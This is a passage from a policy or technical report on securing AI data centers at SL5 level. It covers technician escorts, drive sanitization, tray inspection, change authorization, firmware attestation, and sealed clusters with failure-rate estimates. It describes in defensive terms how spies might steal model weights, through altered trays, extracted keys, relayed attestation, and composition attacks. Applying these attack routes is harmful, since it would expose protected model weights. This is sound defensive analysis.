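A company could avoid escorts by vetting its own technicians to the highest level. But that level is meant for custodians of the weights. It involves interviews with the candidate and their references, new screening every 13 months and restrictions after the person leaves the company. It would also enlarge the group of people the company has to trust most. Vetting fewer technicians keeps that group small but takes more of its members' time for escort duty. (A later section covers the cost of this labor.)

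Repairing a tray in place is also difficult. In an ordinary data center, a supplier can diagnose a fault remotely, but the isolated network rules this out. A visiting technician couldn't plug in a laptop and try things either. The machines that work directly with weights sit in what the draft calls Weight Enclaves, where all code must be tested and signed before use and interactive coding is forbidden. Diagnostic software from outside would first have to be screened in a separate staging area. It may often be simpler to replace the whole tray and repair the old one elsewhere, which means more trays going in and out.

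Companies can reduce the number of visits by saving up repairs. Guo and Tomlinson recommend software that works around failed hardware so that a long training run can continue. If ten trays failed in a week, a company could leave them until Friday and replace them all in one visit with one team of escorts. The accelerators would stand idle until then, but the work per tray would fall a good deal. The burden of access therefore depends more on the number of visits than on the number of parts. Saving up repairs doesn't reduce the work of inspection and disposal in the same way, because each tray must still be inspected and disposed of individually.

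### What leaves with the old tray

A failed tray may still hold secrets. The drives are the obvious concern, but other parts also keep information. Guo and Tomlinson warn that replacing the disks may not remove malicious firmware. It can sit on the motherboard, in network cards and accelerators, or in the management controller, a small separate processor that lets administrators control the machine remotely.

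| Part of the tray | What it may keep without power | Treatment before it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Storage drives | Weights, other files and logs | Sanitize or destroy |
| Main memory and accelerator memory | Normally nothing after a few minutes | Remove all power and wait |
| Motherboard firmware and management controller | Settings, logs, passwords and possibly malicious code | Erase and rewrite, or destroy the chips |
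| Network cards and accelerator firmware | Settings and possibly malicious code | Erase and rewrite, or destroy the chips |
| Keys built into the accelerators | A permanent identity | Remove the device from the list of trusted hardware |

Most of these chips are far too small to hold a large model, but a cryptographic key would fit easily, and a spy could add another storage chip. An altered tray might then need no network connection to get data out. It could be set up to store data and then fail, so that the company would send it back to the supplier with the data inside. The draft's limits on outgoing data would not stop this, so the inspection of arriving trays and the treatment of departing ones depend on each other.

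The SL5 draft barely addresses this stage. It calls for accelerators to detect tampering and suggests they could respond by wiping sensitive data. But its ten groups of controls don't include maintenance or the handling of storage media, and it has no rules on sanitization, warranty returns or resale. This is probably because the first version covers measures that take years to prepare. Thiergart and colleagues say most controls from existing high-security standards will be needed too.

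NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* is the main civilian guidance for drives. It defines sanitization as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort". The current version (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) replaced one from 2014. Jetico, which sells data-erasure software, explains that the guidance still has three methods, clear, purge and destroy, and that a company should verify the result. Clearing overwrites the data and stops simple attempts at recovery. Purging should also defeat laboratory methods and leaves the drive usable, while destroying makes the drive unusable.

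According to BitRaser's *What is Media Sanitization as per NIST?*, another vendor's guide to the 2014 version, the choice depends on how confidential the data is, what kind of device holds it and whether the device will leave the organization's control. A tray that moves to another rack in the same Red Zone could therefore need less treatment than one going back to its manufacturer. If a drive only ever held encrypted data, deleting every copy of the key makes the data unreadable, provided the encryption worked properly and nobody took a copy of the key. But SL5 is meant to protect against attackers who could make a very great effort, so destruction is the safer choice for drives that held weights.

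NIST's guidelines do not apply to national security systems unless the officials responsible for those systems approve them. A SCIF that holds classified data has to follow stricter rules, and the National Security Agency requires solid-state drives to be physically destroyed before they leave classified control. An AI company guarding only its own weights could choose a less destructive method.

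Warranty returns are harder because the supplier usually expects the failed tray back. It may want to find out why the tray failed, repair it and send it to another customer. Large server makers sell contracts that let customers keep failed drives, which solves the easiest part of the problem, but the rest of the tray still has firmware chips. A company could remove or rewrite those chips, although that may void the warranty and erase the evidence the supplier needs to explain the fault. It could instead bring the supplier's engineer to the tray under escort, or destroy the whole tray and pay for a new one.

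A hardware refresh raises the same problem on a larger scale. An ordinary company can sell its old accelerators to recover some of their cost, but a company with a Red Zone would first have to treat every part that keeps data, and it might decide that the remaining risk was not worth the money. A reasonable compromise would be to destroy the drives and firmware chips and sell the rest for parts. The company could also move older trays to less sensitive work in the same facility, which would delay the decision for a few years.

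### Inspecting before the hardware is needed

One objection is that if inspection is the slow part, a company could do it in bulk before it needs the hardware. It could send a year's supply of spare trays to a laboratory outside the Red Zone, inspect every one and keep those that passed in a bonded store, which is a locked room with seals, an inventory and a record of everyone who enters. When a tray failed, a technician would replace it with an inspected one. The inspection would take as long as before, but the cluster wouldn't have to wait for it.

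This is a good answer to the problem of delay, and nothing in the draft forbids it. New trays contain no secrets, so the laboratory would not need a Red Zone of its own. It could buy X-ray equipment once and use it for several facilities. Bulk deliveries also let inspectors compare many identical units, which makes an odd one easier to notice. A spy would have less chance to target a particular repair if the replacement had already spent six months in the store.

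Preparation would matter even more for a company that planned to switch to SL5 within the task force's six-month target. If it had 10,000 uninspected trays when the switch began, it would have to inspect about 55 a day. It could avoid most of that work by inspecting each tray on arrival and keeping good records afterward.

The store has to be nearly as secure as the room, because anyone with access to the store or the van could alter a tray after its inspection. The inspections in NIST's catalog are for equipment that has left areas the organization controls, so a trip on public roads might call for at least a check of the seals. A spare's firmware may also need updating by the time a technician installs it, and a hardware refresh can leave a company with a store full of trays for machines it no longer runs.

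Bulk inspection doesn't reduce the work in the later steps. The technician still needs to enter with the right people, and the old tray still needs treatment before it leaves. Bulk inspection also can't replace the periodic inspections of hardware already in use. An inspector can't X-ray a tray in a rack, so somebody has to shut it down and take it out. A company that inspected each of its 10,000 trays once a year would remove about 27 a day. That could be more than the number that fail, and every removal would give a dishonest technician another opportunity to tamper with a tray.

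## The view that changes should be approved by design and checked continuously

A tray that has passed inspection still needs permission to join the computer system, and in a large cluster nobody could decide each case from scratch. If a facility took in 24 replacement parts a day and each waited 64 days, the average time to authorize a contractor's classified system, about 1,500 parts would be waiting at any time.

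No official asks for this, because system rules generally treat an identical replacement as maintenance. But the figure helps explain why a more systematic approach is appealing. Under that approach, an official approves a design and a procedure for changing it, and software then checks every new unit against the design. People step in when a check fails or the design has to change.

### How a system authorization handles change

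The approach builds on rules that federal agencies already use for their computers. Under NIST's Risk Management Framework, last revised in 2018, the owner of a system records its approved hardware, firmware, software, settings and connections in a configuration baseline. Before anyone changes the system from that baseline, someone must analyze how the change would affect security, and someone with authority must approve or reject the change.

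Minor changes end there, but a "significant change" can go back to the authorizing official. NIST defines it as one "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system", as quoted in FedRAMP's *Significant Changes*. (FedRAMP is the federal program that approves cloud services for unclassified government data.) NIST's examples include a new or upgraded hardware platform, but an example counts only if it fits the definition. Adding an identical tray should not count as significant, but moving to a new generation of accelerators probably does. The official can accept a significant change after a partial reassessment or require reauthorization, which is a new decision about the whole system.

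*Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that the rules do not precisely define a "significant" change. A program manager can install an update and hope the official agrees that it was minor, or hold it back for months while waiting for a review. Authorizations also expire. They can last three years, but officials often grant shorter ones, for instance when a program has funding for only one year.

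A system that handles sensitive compartmented information needs an authorization from the intelligence community, even if the Defense Department has already approved it. The community's directive on computer security, ICD 503, largely uses the same NIST standards, so baselines and impact analysis work much the same way. Carroll says the intelligence agencies can be faster because a company deals with one authorizing organization and one process.

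### Approving a design once

Type authorization lets an official approve many identical copies of a system with one decision. The owner builds a reference version, and assessors test it. The official then signs a single set of documents, which includes the conditions each site must meet, such as guards, power and network protection. A site that installs another copy then has to show only that the copy matches the reference version and that the site meets the conditions.

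A rack is a natural unit for approval by design, since an AI company may install hundreds of the same model. But racks of the same model may differ, because manufacturers change suppliers for memory chips or power supplies in the middle of a production run and often revise firmware. A useful design would therefore have to name the permitted alternatives for each part, and assessors would have to test those too.

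The approval might also not apply to other groups or missions. Carroll explains that a federal authorization covers people and procedures as well as technology, so the same software needs a separate authorization when a different group uses it for a different mission. Agencies are supposed to reuse each other's assessments, but officials want different documents and controls, and often cannot find out whether an earlier assessment exists, so many programs give up on reuse and start again.

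According to Carroll, an application built on a shared government platform that already has approval can inherit more than 80% of its required security controls. A standard rack might similarly spare each new facility some of the assessment, but the 80% figure comes from software, and nobody has published one for accelerators.

### Replacing the expiry date with monitoring

Ongoing authorization removes the need to fully reauthorize a system every few years. After the first approval, the system owner and the authorizing official agree on what to monitor, how often to report it and which results need a decision. The official reviews the results at the agreed intervals, or sooner after a serious event, and keeps accepting the risk as long as the results stay within bounds.

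The best-known precedent is Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit that obtained a continuous authorization in 2018. The authorizing official approved the unit's process for building and testing software, and developers could then release updates without a new authorization for each one. In 2024 the Defense Department set criteria for other programs seeking continuous authorization, including active cyber defense and continuous monitoring of security controls. An approved procedure for admitting replacement trays would apply the same idea to hardware.

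Guo and Tomlinson also argue that AI data centers need continuous checks through automatic, real-time logging, because traditional audits capture only a single moment. Their reasons concern changing models and data more than changing hardware. They recommend "verification-by-design", which means building testing and monitoring into a data center from the earliest stages.

Continuous monitoring became a formal federal requirement in 2014, but Carroll finds that it is still one of the least consistently performed parts of the process. Much of the work is manual, and it needs attention from officials who may be responsible for hundreds of systems. Hardware could be easier to monitor than most things, because a well-designed chip can report its identity and firmware automatically. But if the official who receives the reports has no time to read them, the company's authorization continues by default.

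### FedRAMP's change notices

FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification*, launched on June 24, 2026, contains the most detailed public rules for sorting changes. Under FedRAMP's older process, a provider generally needed an agency's approval before making a significant change. The new rules let the provider classify the change itself and, in most cases, give notice instead of seeking approval. FedRAMP's examples come from cloud services, so the table's last column is an analogy.

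| Type of change | What the provider must do | Closest equivalent in an AI cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | No notice | Replacing a failed tray with an identical one |
| Adaptive | Give notice within 10 business days after finishing | Switching to an equivalent part that requires small edits to the security plan |
| Transformative | Send initial plans at least 30 business days before starting and final plans at least 10 before, then report within 5 days of finishing and again within 5 days of verifying the result | Installing a new generation of accelerators with new management software |
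| Change of certification class | Obtain a new assessment | Moving the cluster to a different class of approval |

A routine change has to be regular as well as small. FedRAMP says a provider that replaces all its physical firewalls to fix a vulnerability is obviously not making a routine change. By the same reasoning, replacing one tray would not require notice, but replacing every tray in a facility because of a firmware flaw probably would. In an emergency, the provider can act first and send the paperwork afterward.

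The provider must keep records of how it classified each change and show them to FedRAMP on request. Each notice has to explain the classification, name the person who approved the change and include the impact analysis. If a transformative change involves security decisions that need human judgment, the provider should also have an independent assessor review the plan in advance. FedRAMP can still require a provider under a corrective action plan to get approval before making changes.

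These rules would suit a cluster well, but they don't cover one in a SCIF, because FedRAMP approves only unclassified services. Providers could first adopt the rules on July 4, 2026, and those with existing approvals don't have to follow them until January 2027, with a grace period after that. FedRAMP (2025) predicted that an early version would remove one of the largest barriers to government use of technology, but it is too soon to know how honestly providers will sort their own changes.

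### What the Defense Department has changed

The Defense Department has moved toward the same ideas, at least in its announcements. In 2025 its acting chief information officer, Katie Arrington, called the existing authorizations "archaic" and spoke of blowing up the Risk Management Framework. That September the department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which emphasizes automation and continuous monitoring. It also promised to reuse assessments across systems.

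MeriTalk's *DoD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* reported that the construct replaces the old framework. But two months later, CSIAC's *DoW Cybersecurity Policy Chart* (2025), a guide to the department's policies, still listed the instruction that implements the old framework. The construct seems to have begun as a change of direction rather than a new set of rules, and in August 2026 Carroll judged it too recent to assess.

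In Section 1521 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, Congress requires timelines for authorization decisions, written reasons when an approval stalls, and a way to appeal delays. The section applies to the military but not to the officials who authorize systems for intelligence agencies, so a cluster in a SCIF might not benefit. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect in September 2026, promotes the reuse of software across the department.

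Most of these reforms were written for software. Carroll notes that Congress has focused on cloud services and that AI systems with their own hardware outside the cloud may gain little. An AI company that wanted standing approval for hardware swaps would probably have to negotiate it with its authorizing official.

### Admitting a replacement tray automatically

The automatic check would depend on attestation, a signed cryptographic proof of which device is present and what firmware it is running. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires it for accelerators that work directly with model weights. A company could build an admission procedure around it as follows:

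1. The authorizing official approves a rack design, including the models allowed in each slot, the firmware for each part and the steps of this procedure.
2. When a tray passes inspection, staff add its parts to a list of permitted devices. Each part has a private key that never leaves the chip, and the list holds the matching public key.
3. A technician installs the tray. At first the network connects it only to a checking server, so it can't reach the weights or the other trays.
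4. As the tray starts up, each piece of firmware takes a digital fingerprint of the next piece before running it. A protected area of the chip, called the root of trust, stores the fingerprints.
5. The server sends a random number, and each part signs that number and its fingerprints with its private key. Because the number is new each time, an attacker can't replay an old answer.
6. The server compares the signatures with the list of permitted devices and the fingerprints with the approved firmware. If everything matches, it releases the keys that let the tray communicate with its neighbors, updates the hardware inventory and logs the result.

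The whole exchange could take minutes. The draft calls for accelerators to authenticate each other before exchanging data, without relying on the ordinary processors beside them. It also calls for the company to keep verifying attestations after a device joins.

If a check fails, the tray stays isolated and a person investigates. A tray with old firmware may only need an update and a second check. An unknown device is more serious because it could mean a clerical error or a swapped part, so staff should remove the tray and examine it. If several trays from one delivery fail in the same way, the company should stop admitting trays from that delivery.

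Continuous checking could raise too many false alarms. Suppose each tray has 20 parts that attest, and a sound part fails a check once in 1,000 times. Each new tray then has about a 2% chance of raising a false alarm, so at 24 new trays a day the staff would deal with one about every two days. But if the company also rechecked 10,000 installed trays once a day, it would run 200,000 checks and get about 200 false alarms a day, which is too many for anyone to investigate properly. An error rate of one in ten million would reduce that to about one every 50 days, so continuous checking needs far more reliable equipment than checking trays only when they arrive.

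The lists of approved devices and firmware versions are an obvious target, because anyone who can add an entry can admit almost anything. Every legitimate firmware update also requires an edit. The SL5 draft calls for two people to approve sensitive commands and lets each company decide which commands are sensitive. Changes to these lists should be included. Guo and Tomlinson similarly want a person to give final approval for critical actions. That requirement would suit changes to the lists better than the admission of each tray.

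On an isolated network, the checking server couldn't look up on a chipmaker's website whether a key had been revoked, so staff would have to bring that information in by hand. If they fell a month behind, the server could admit a device whose key the manufacturer had already revoked.

### What attestation cannot show

A valid attestation proves that a chip holds a particular key and that its firmware had the expected fingerprints when it started. It doesn't cover components that take no part in the exchange, such as a recording device soldered to the tray. Cables, pumps and most power supplies have no keys, so inspectors have to check them physically.

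An attacker who alters the chip can also defeat the check. A chip altered at the factory may have a genuine key and report correct firmware while hidden circuits do something else. An attacker might instead extract the key from a genuine chip and put it in a fake one. Or they could pass the server's random number to a genuine tray elsewhere and send back its answer, which would work because a signature doesn't prove where the signer is.

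Approved firmware can have flaws too. Attestation would correctly identify it as the approved version, and an attacker could exploit the flaw an hour later without changing any of the fingerprints taken at startup. Regular checks catch the attack only if it changes something the chip measures.

Attestation also does not cover emissions. A badly fitted panel or a different power supply could change the signals a tray emits without changing its firmware. An automatic admission system could therefore keep the computer system's records accurate while the room's emissions review went out of date.

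### What current accelerators lack

Even the parts that attestation should cover are incomplete in current hardware. Thiergart and colleagues found that memory isolation and code verification in Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depend on a protected area of the ordinary processor. The draft calls for the accelerator to control both, so that an attacker who takes over the rest of the machine still can't read the model. Thiergart and colleagues also note that commercial makers exclude physical attacks from the threats their products are meant to resist, although a spy with a technician's badge could attempt one.

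A third gap concerns what approved code can do in combination. A chip might check that every operation is signed, but an attacker could arrange harmless operations in an order that leaks the weights. The draft calls this a composition attack and says that current products have no defense against it. It mentions two possible answers:

- Firmware could check that operations run in an approved order. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, does this and also removes the ordinary processor from the set of parts that the user has to trust.
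- The company could combine many small operations into larger programs and verify that those don't leak data, alone or together. This needs no help from the chipmaker but may make the company's software more complicated.

The task force leaves open whether suitable accelerators will be available in time and whether either answer would work for real training. Until then, a company could still use attestation to catch wrong parts and outdated firmware, which are probably much more common than spies. It should still inspect the trays that handle weights, even when they pass the check.

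### Who should approve the design

If software admits the trays, the important human decision is approving the design and the admission rules. The SL5 draft lets a company's own security chief or site manager accredit its facility, but an appendix lists it as an open question whether this self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. The question is fair because the company would lose money whenever its own official refused accreditation.

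Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report that introduced SL5, gives a reason in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* to doubt that companies would be strict enough. A company bears only part of the harm if someone steals or sabotages its model, and it can fall behind less secure competitors if it spends heavily on security. Nevo wants the government to own the most secure AI data centers and run them through partnerships, as the Energy Department does with its national laboratories. He also proposes that government teams attack the data centers every quarter, using previously unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and insider credentials. These tests could find weaknesses that continuous firmware checks would miss.

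Government officials have the opposite incentive. Carroll points out that an authorizing official can get into trouble for a breach but not for a delay, so asking for more documents is always the safe choice. The official may also know little about the technology, and some assessors have demanded physical hardware paperwork for systems that run entirely in the cloud. Officials aren't fully independent either, since companies go "authorizing official shopping" for someone who asks for less.

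Published approval times vary widely. Carroll found no government-wide figures, but a cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects found timelines of up to 36 months. GSA (2025), the agency that runs FedRAMP, says FedRAMP authorizations once took more than a year on average but took about five weeks by August 2025. FedRAMP (2025) reported 30 days or less for its older type of review in June 2025. Those times are measured from when a company submits its application, but much of the delay Carroll describes happens earlier, while companies look for an official and try to learn what that official wants. The industry's estimate of 12 to 18 months for a SCIF covers the room but not the computers.

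No comparable figures exist for private self-certification. A chief security officer could presumably approve a new rack design in days if the tests were ready, but the tests would take as long as they would for a government official.

Staffing limits the government more than the company. According to Carroll, FedRAMP considers hiring and keeping enough people its greatest risk. Few officials understand both classified systems and AI hardware. A company can hire assessors more easily, but it would be paying them to look for problems that could delay its own hardware.

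Independent assessors offer a compromise. In the federal system, outside contractors may assess a system, but by law only a government official may decide to accept the risk. An AI company protecting its own weights is not bound by that rule and could let an outside body make the decision. That body would need a standard to apply, and IAPS found that none existed specifically for AI data centers. IAPS argued that such a standard would let companies prove their security to investors, insurers and customers.

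Guo and Tomlinson's work is a step toward such a standard, but it is voluntary and covers only the computing environment, leaving buildings, supply chains and staff to a related project. Wiley Rein (2026), in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, thinks the final version may be included in government contracts, as earlier NIST guidance was.

An outside body and the company's own security staff could divide the decisions between them. The outside body would approve each new rack design and the rules for admitting parts, perhaps once or twice a year, and the staff would handle the daily swaps. The outside body would also need to review a sample of the changes the company had classified as routine, since a company in a hurry would be most tempted to cut corners there.

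## The view that hardware should be sealed in and left alone

Automatic admission makes each hardware change quicker to approve, but a company could also reduce the conflict by making fewer changes. It could fill a room with inspected hardware, close it, and leave failed parts in their racks until a planned visit months or years later. Between visits there would be no new trays to inspect, no repair technicians to escort and no old drives to destroy. The records supporting the room's approvals would stay accurate because nobody would be moving anything.

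The drawback is that the cluster gradually shrinks and ages. How much this matters depends largely on how much working hardware each failure also puts out of use.

### Designs that keep people out

The closest published design is in RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026). It is a purpose-built SL5 facility for inference (running trained models to answer requests), and it is designed to protect those models from the most advanced state attackers.

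The design divides the system into strictly separated partitions, so that an attacker who breaks into one doesn't automatically reach the others. Data diodes, links that physically carry data in only one direction, control what passes between systems. A simple diode is an optical fiber with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. An inference service must receive questions and send answers, so it would presumably need at least one diode each way. RAND also wants components with as few features as possible, and mathematical proofs that the rules for passing messages between partitions work as intended.

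RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. Fixed software makes it easier to keep the same hardware, since nobody needs new accelerators to run a program that never changes. But it also means a flaw in the software may remain for a long time.

RAND's summary of the design does not cover maintenance, failed parts or replacement, and it contains no position on accreditation. Restricted access would make frequent repairs awkward, but leaving failed parts in place needs to be supported by other evidence.

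Some of that evidence comes from a related exercise in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026). To protect an AI data center from a nation-state, Comer and Young listed the steps in its operation and removed every step it could do without. They ended up with fixed software, no networking, restricted physical inputs and as few people on site as possible. They also chose a service that tolerates delays and runs intermittently, which means the operator does not need to send in a technician whenever something breaks. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside".

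Sealing could also happen on a much smaller scale. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that would store a model's weights and do all the computation on them internally. Technicians could then work on the cables and pumps around it with less risk to the weights. But nobody could open a failed module to repair it, so the company would have to replace the whole device and probably destroy the old one.

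### Running with failed parts in place

A cluster that nobody repairs needs spare machines from the start. *AIReSim* (2026), a simulator of failures in large AI clusters, models "warm standbys", which are extra servers assigned to a job before it begins. When a working server fails, a standby replaces it without the job going through the usual machine selection and restart. The network also needs spare links so that its switches can send traffic around a broken one.

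Some faults can be repaired without a technician. In the *AIReSim* simulator, most faulty servers first go through automated repair, and technicians step in only if that fails. A sealed cluster would keep the automated step but lose the slower, more reliable manual one. It could also retire servers that keep failing, as the simulator does with a score for each server. If the simulated cluster runs out of both working and spare servers, the job stalls until some come back from repair. In a sealed room, none would come back until the next visit, so the job would have to continue on fewer machines or stop.

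The number of spares depends on the failure rate. If a share f of the accelerators fails each year and nobody repairs them, the share still working after t years is

(1 − f)^t.

If 5% of accelerators fail each year, about 86% still work after three years and 77% after five. A company that needed 10,000 working accelerators at the end of three years would have to install about 11,700 at the start. At a 10% annual failure rate, it would need about 13,700.

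The formula assumes a constant failure rate, but new electronics often fail more in their first weeks of use. A company could deal with many of these early failures by running the hardware under heavy load for some weeks before sealing the room. The weapons laboratories got a similar benefit by starting their machines on unclassified work.

### When one failure stops a tray or a rack

The 86% figure also assumes that when one accelerator fails, the others keep working. If a tray has four accelerators and stops working when any of them fails, it survives three years only if all four do. The share of trays still working is then 0.86 to the fourth power, or about 54%. If a rack of 72 accelerators stopped at its first failure, almost no racks would survive three years.

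| Yearly failure rate | Accelerators working after three years | Trays of 4 with no failure | Racks of 72 with no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 89% | 11% |
| 5% | 86% | 54% | About 1 in 65,000 |
| 10% | 73% | 28% | Almost none |

If 5% of accelerators failed each year, the average rack would have its first failure after a little more than three months. A sealed cluster would therefore be unworkable unless its racks could tolerate failures. If a rack needed only 64 of its 72 accelerators, about 99% of racks would still be usable after one year, 73% after two and 28% after three. Because many racks would run out of spares at about the same time, an operator would want to schedule a visit before the end of the second year.

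Other parts fail as well. According to *HardwareDx* (2026), which describes a system for diagnosing faults in data centers, each machine has more than 100 replaceable units. If each of 100 parts had a 0.5% chance of failing in a year, and any failure stopped the machine, about 61% of machines would last one year and 22% would last three. Real machines do better where they have backup fans or power supplies. A sealed cluster would need backups for many more parts than an ordinary one.

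### Replacing parts in planned batches

Most operators would have options between daily repairs and no repairs at all, such as saving up repairs for several months instead of a week.

A formula for data centers in orbit, where repairs are even harder, helps to compare schedules. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) counts each failure by the computing power it removes and the time until someone restores it:

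share of capacity lost ≈ (sum of power lost × hours lost) ÷ (total power × hours in the year).

A cluster of 10,000 identical accelerators with a 5% yearly failure rate has about 500 failures a year. If technicians come once a year, a failed accelerator waits an average of six months for repair, and the cluster loses about 2.5% of its capacity over the year. If each failure takes down a tray of four, the loss is close to 10%. Quarterly visits would reduce that to about 2.5%. These estimates are approximate and become inaccurate when failures overlap, as they soon would if each one stopped a whole rack.

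So four visits a year could keep this cluster at more than 97% of its capacity, even with every failure disabling a full tray. This would greatly reduce escort duty, but staff would still have to inspect more than 100 trays and dispose of as many at each visit. To avoid that work, the company has to leave the failed trays in place until the whole generation is due for replacement.

### Microsoft's underwater data center

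Data centers that run without repairs are an old idea. *A Monte-Carlo Approach to Lifespan Failure Performance Analysis of the Network Fabric* (2014) simulated failures in self-contained modules meant for remote places with electricity, water and broadband but no maintenance staff nearby. The best-known real test began in 2018, when Microsoft lowered a sealed steel cylinder to the seafloor off Scotland's Orkney Islands.

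The cylinder was about the size of a shipping container. According to Microsoft's *Project Natick*, it held 12 racks with 864 servers, used 240 kilowatts and was filled with dry nitrogen. Microsoft designed it to run for up to five years without maintenance, after which a ship would retrieve it and workers would load it with new computers. Servers that failed early would stay offline. The actual test lasted from June 2018 to July 2020.

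DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more* gives slightly different counts, with 6 of 855 underwater servers (0.7%) failing in 25 months, compared with 8 of 135 (5.9%) in a control group on land. These figures match Microsoft's statement that the underwater failure rate was one-eighth of the rate on land. The yearly rates are about 0.3% underwater and 2.9% on land. At those rates, about 98% of the underwater servers would have survived the planned five years without repairs, compared with about 86% on land.

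Because so few servers failed, the true failure rate on land could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to more than 20 times the rate underwater. Even a threefold difference would be a large improvement.

The cause is less clear. Microsoft suspected that nitrogen helped because it is less corrosive than oxygen, and that it also helped to have nobody bumping the servers while replacing parts. The steady temperature may have helped too. If people cause many of the failures, a sealed room on land could get some of the same benefit, and every repair visit to an ordinary cluster carries a small risk of breaking something else. A company could also fill its room with nitrogen, but anyone who entered without breathing equipment would suffocate, so visits would be harder to arrange.

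Microsoft has since ended the project. Noelle Walsh, who runs its data centers, told DCD, "my team worked on it, and it worked", but said she was not building any more. ITPro's *Microsoft scrapped its 'Project Natick' underwater data center trial* called the project largely a success that made little practical sense. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examined whether a country could hide AI training under the sea. It reports that many observers blamed the project's end on the difficulty of servicing and upgrading sealed hardware.

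### Why the result may not carry over to accelerators

Natick had no GPUs. Its racks averaged 20 kilowatts, much less than a dense accelerator rack draws today, and fans moved the heat from the servers to heat exchangers cooled by seawater. Nitrogen would not prevent a leaking hose or a blocked cooling plate in a liquid-cooled rack, and one leak could disable several trays.

The network is probably a bigger problem. Teague and colleagues consider optical failures arguably the most severe reliability problem in large clusters, and a less corrosive atmosphere doesn't reduce them as it does chip failures. The usual remedies are to unplug a transceiver (the part that converts electrical signals to light) and plug it back in, or to clean dust off the fiber. Both have to be done by hand, so sealing the room might keep out some of the dust but would also prevent these repairs.

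Natick's servers could also work fairly independently, so when one failed, software moved its jobs to others. A large training run links thousands of accelerators, so one fault can interrupt all of them. Meta's training run for Llama 3 stopped unexpectedly about once every three hours. Teague and colleagues concluded that a state could train a large model underwater if it paid for many redundant links and spare machines, but would still fall badly behind schedule. A sealed room on land is much easier to open than a cylinder on the seafloor, so an AI company could avoid the worst of these delays by going in to make repairs, though it would lose some of the benefit of sealing each time.

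### What sealing would do for accreditation

Sealing fits well with the rules for SCIFs. If no equipment changes, the equipment list in the TEMPEST checklist and the hardware inventory in the system authorization both stay accurate. Failed drives stay inside the approved room, where they need no immediate treatment. When the hardware reaches the end of its life, the accrediting official can review the replacement as one project. With a five-year cycle, the company could time the replacement to coincide with the official's inspection, which also happens every five years.

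Sealing the hardware in would not remove the need to go inside. The security officer could carry out a SCIF's yearly inspection without touching the hardware. But the periodic hardware inspections in the SL5 draft are harder to reconcile with a sealed cluster, because they involve taking trays out.

Sealing also makes the first inspection more important. A spy would have fewer chances to get an altered tray into the room, but one that inspectors missed could stay there for years. On the other hand, the company would know exactly when the inspections had to be finished.

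### The work it suits

The spare accelerators are the most obvious cost. The company could give them less urgent work until other machines failed, but it would still have to buy them years before it needed them. The loss from aging hardware may be larger. Teague and colleagues put the gap between GPU generations at 12 to 18 months, so a room sealed for three years would end up two or three generations behind. A company that competes on the speed and price of its models would find this hard to accept.

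Sealing works particularly poorly for research clusters, because researchers change the software constantly and their experiments may need the machines connected in new ways. The Weight Enclaves in the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues are meant for training, fine-tuning and studying models' internal workings as well as for inference, and fixed software would rule out much of that work.

Sealing is most plausible for running a finished model that rarely changes. If each copy of the model fits on a few trays, a failure stops only one copy. RAND recommends its design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. An intelligence agency analyzing documents overnight could probably tolerate a slowly shrinking cluster and an occasional outage. Emergency responders would need more spare capacity, because they can't choose when they need the service.

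An AI company could use a sealed site for this kind of work and keep an ordinary, frequently repaired cluster for research. But the research cluster would also hold weights, often those of newer and more capable models, and a spy could try to steal those instead.

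## How often AI cluster hardware and wiring change

Sealing a room is practical only if parts rarely fail and the company can wait years for better ones. Inspecting every new tray is manageable at one tray a week and very hard at one an hour. All four views therefore depend on how often hardware and wiring change. Operators publish a fair amount about failures, much less about how many parts they replace, and almost nothing about how often they move cables.

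### What the Llama 3 figures count

The best-known figures come from Meta's 2024 report on training its Llama 3 model. On a cluster of up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 accelerators, training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) quotes the same totals, and the causes in Meta's own table do add up to 419. (One percentage in that table is wrong. It puts faulty GPUs at 30.1% of the interruptions, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%.) Scaled to a year, the rate per accelerator is

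(419 ÷ 16,384) × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 0.17,

or about 17 interruptions a year per 100 accelerators. Just over half came from the accelerators themselves: 148 from faulty GPUs and 72 from faults in the GPUs' memory. Those alone give about 9 a year per 100, which people sometimes quote as the share of GPUs that die each year. But Meta counted interruptions to training, not parts that technicians replaced.

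Many interruptions don't lead to a hardware replacement. A GPU can hit a temporary memory error, or a link can drop for a few seconds, and the same machine can then carry on. *Leto* (2026), a paper on resuming training with the hardware that survives a failure, cites two production studies in which restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures (in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance) and 73% (in a study of 256 GPUs). The remaining failures required a hardware reset, repair or replacement.

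Even then, the first step is often to remove the machine from the job while leaving it in the building. Automatic removal and a restart resolved 73.1% of incidents in a three-month training job and 56.8% in a one-month job, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025). When technicians go to the machine, they may only need to unplug a part and plug it back in. Google's plan for a suspect processor is to try that first, then swap the processor, and only then swap the motherboard. The part that appears to have failed may also not be the one that needs repair. When machines reported several missing GPUs, the diagnostic system in *HardwareDx* recommended repairing the PCIe links that connect GPUs to the rest of the machine in 76% of cases, and the GPUs themselves in 8.5%.

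Counting interruptions can also understate the amount of repair work. A failed backup fan or a fault in an idle machine doesn't stop training. After a wrong diagnosis, technicians may replace several working parts before they find the faulty one.

### Newer field studies

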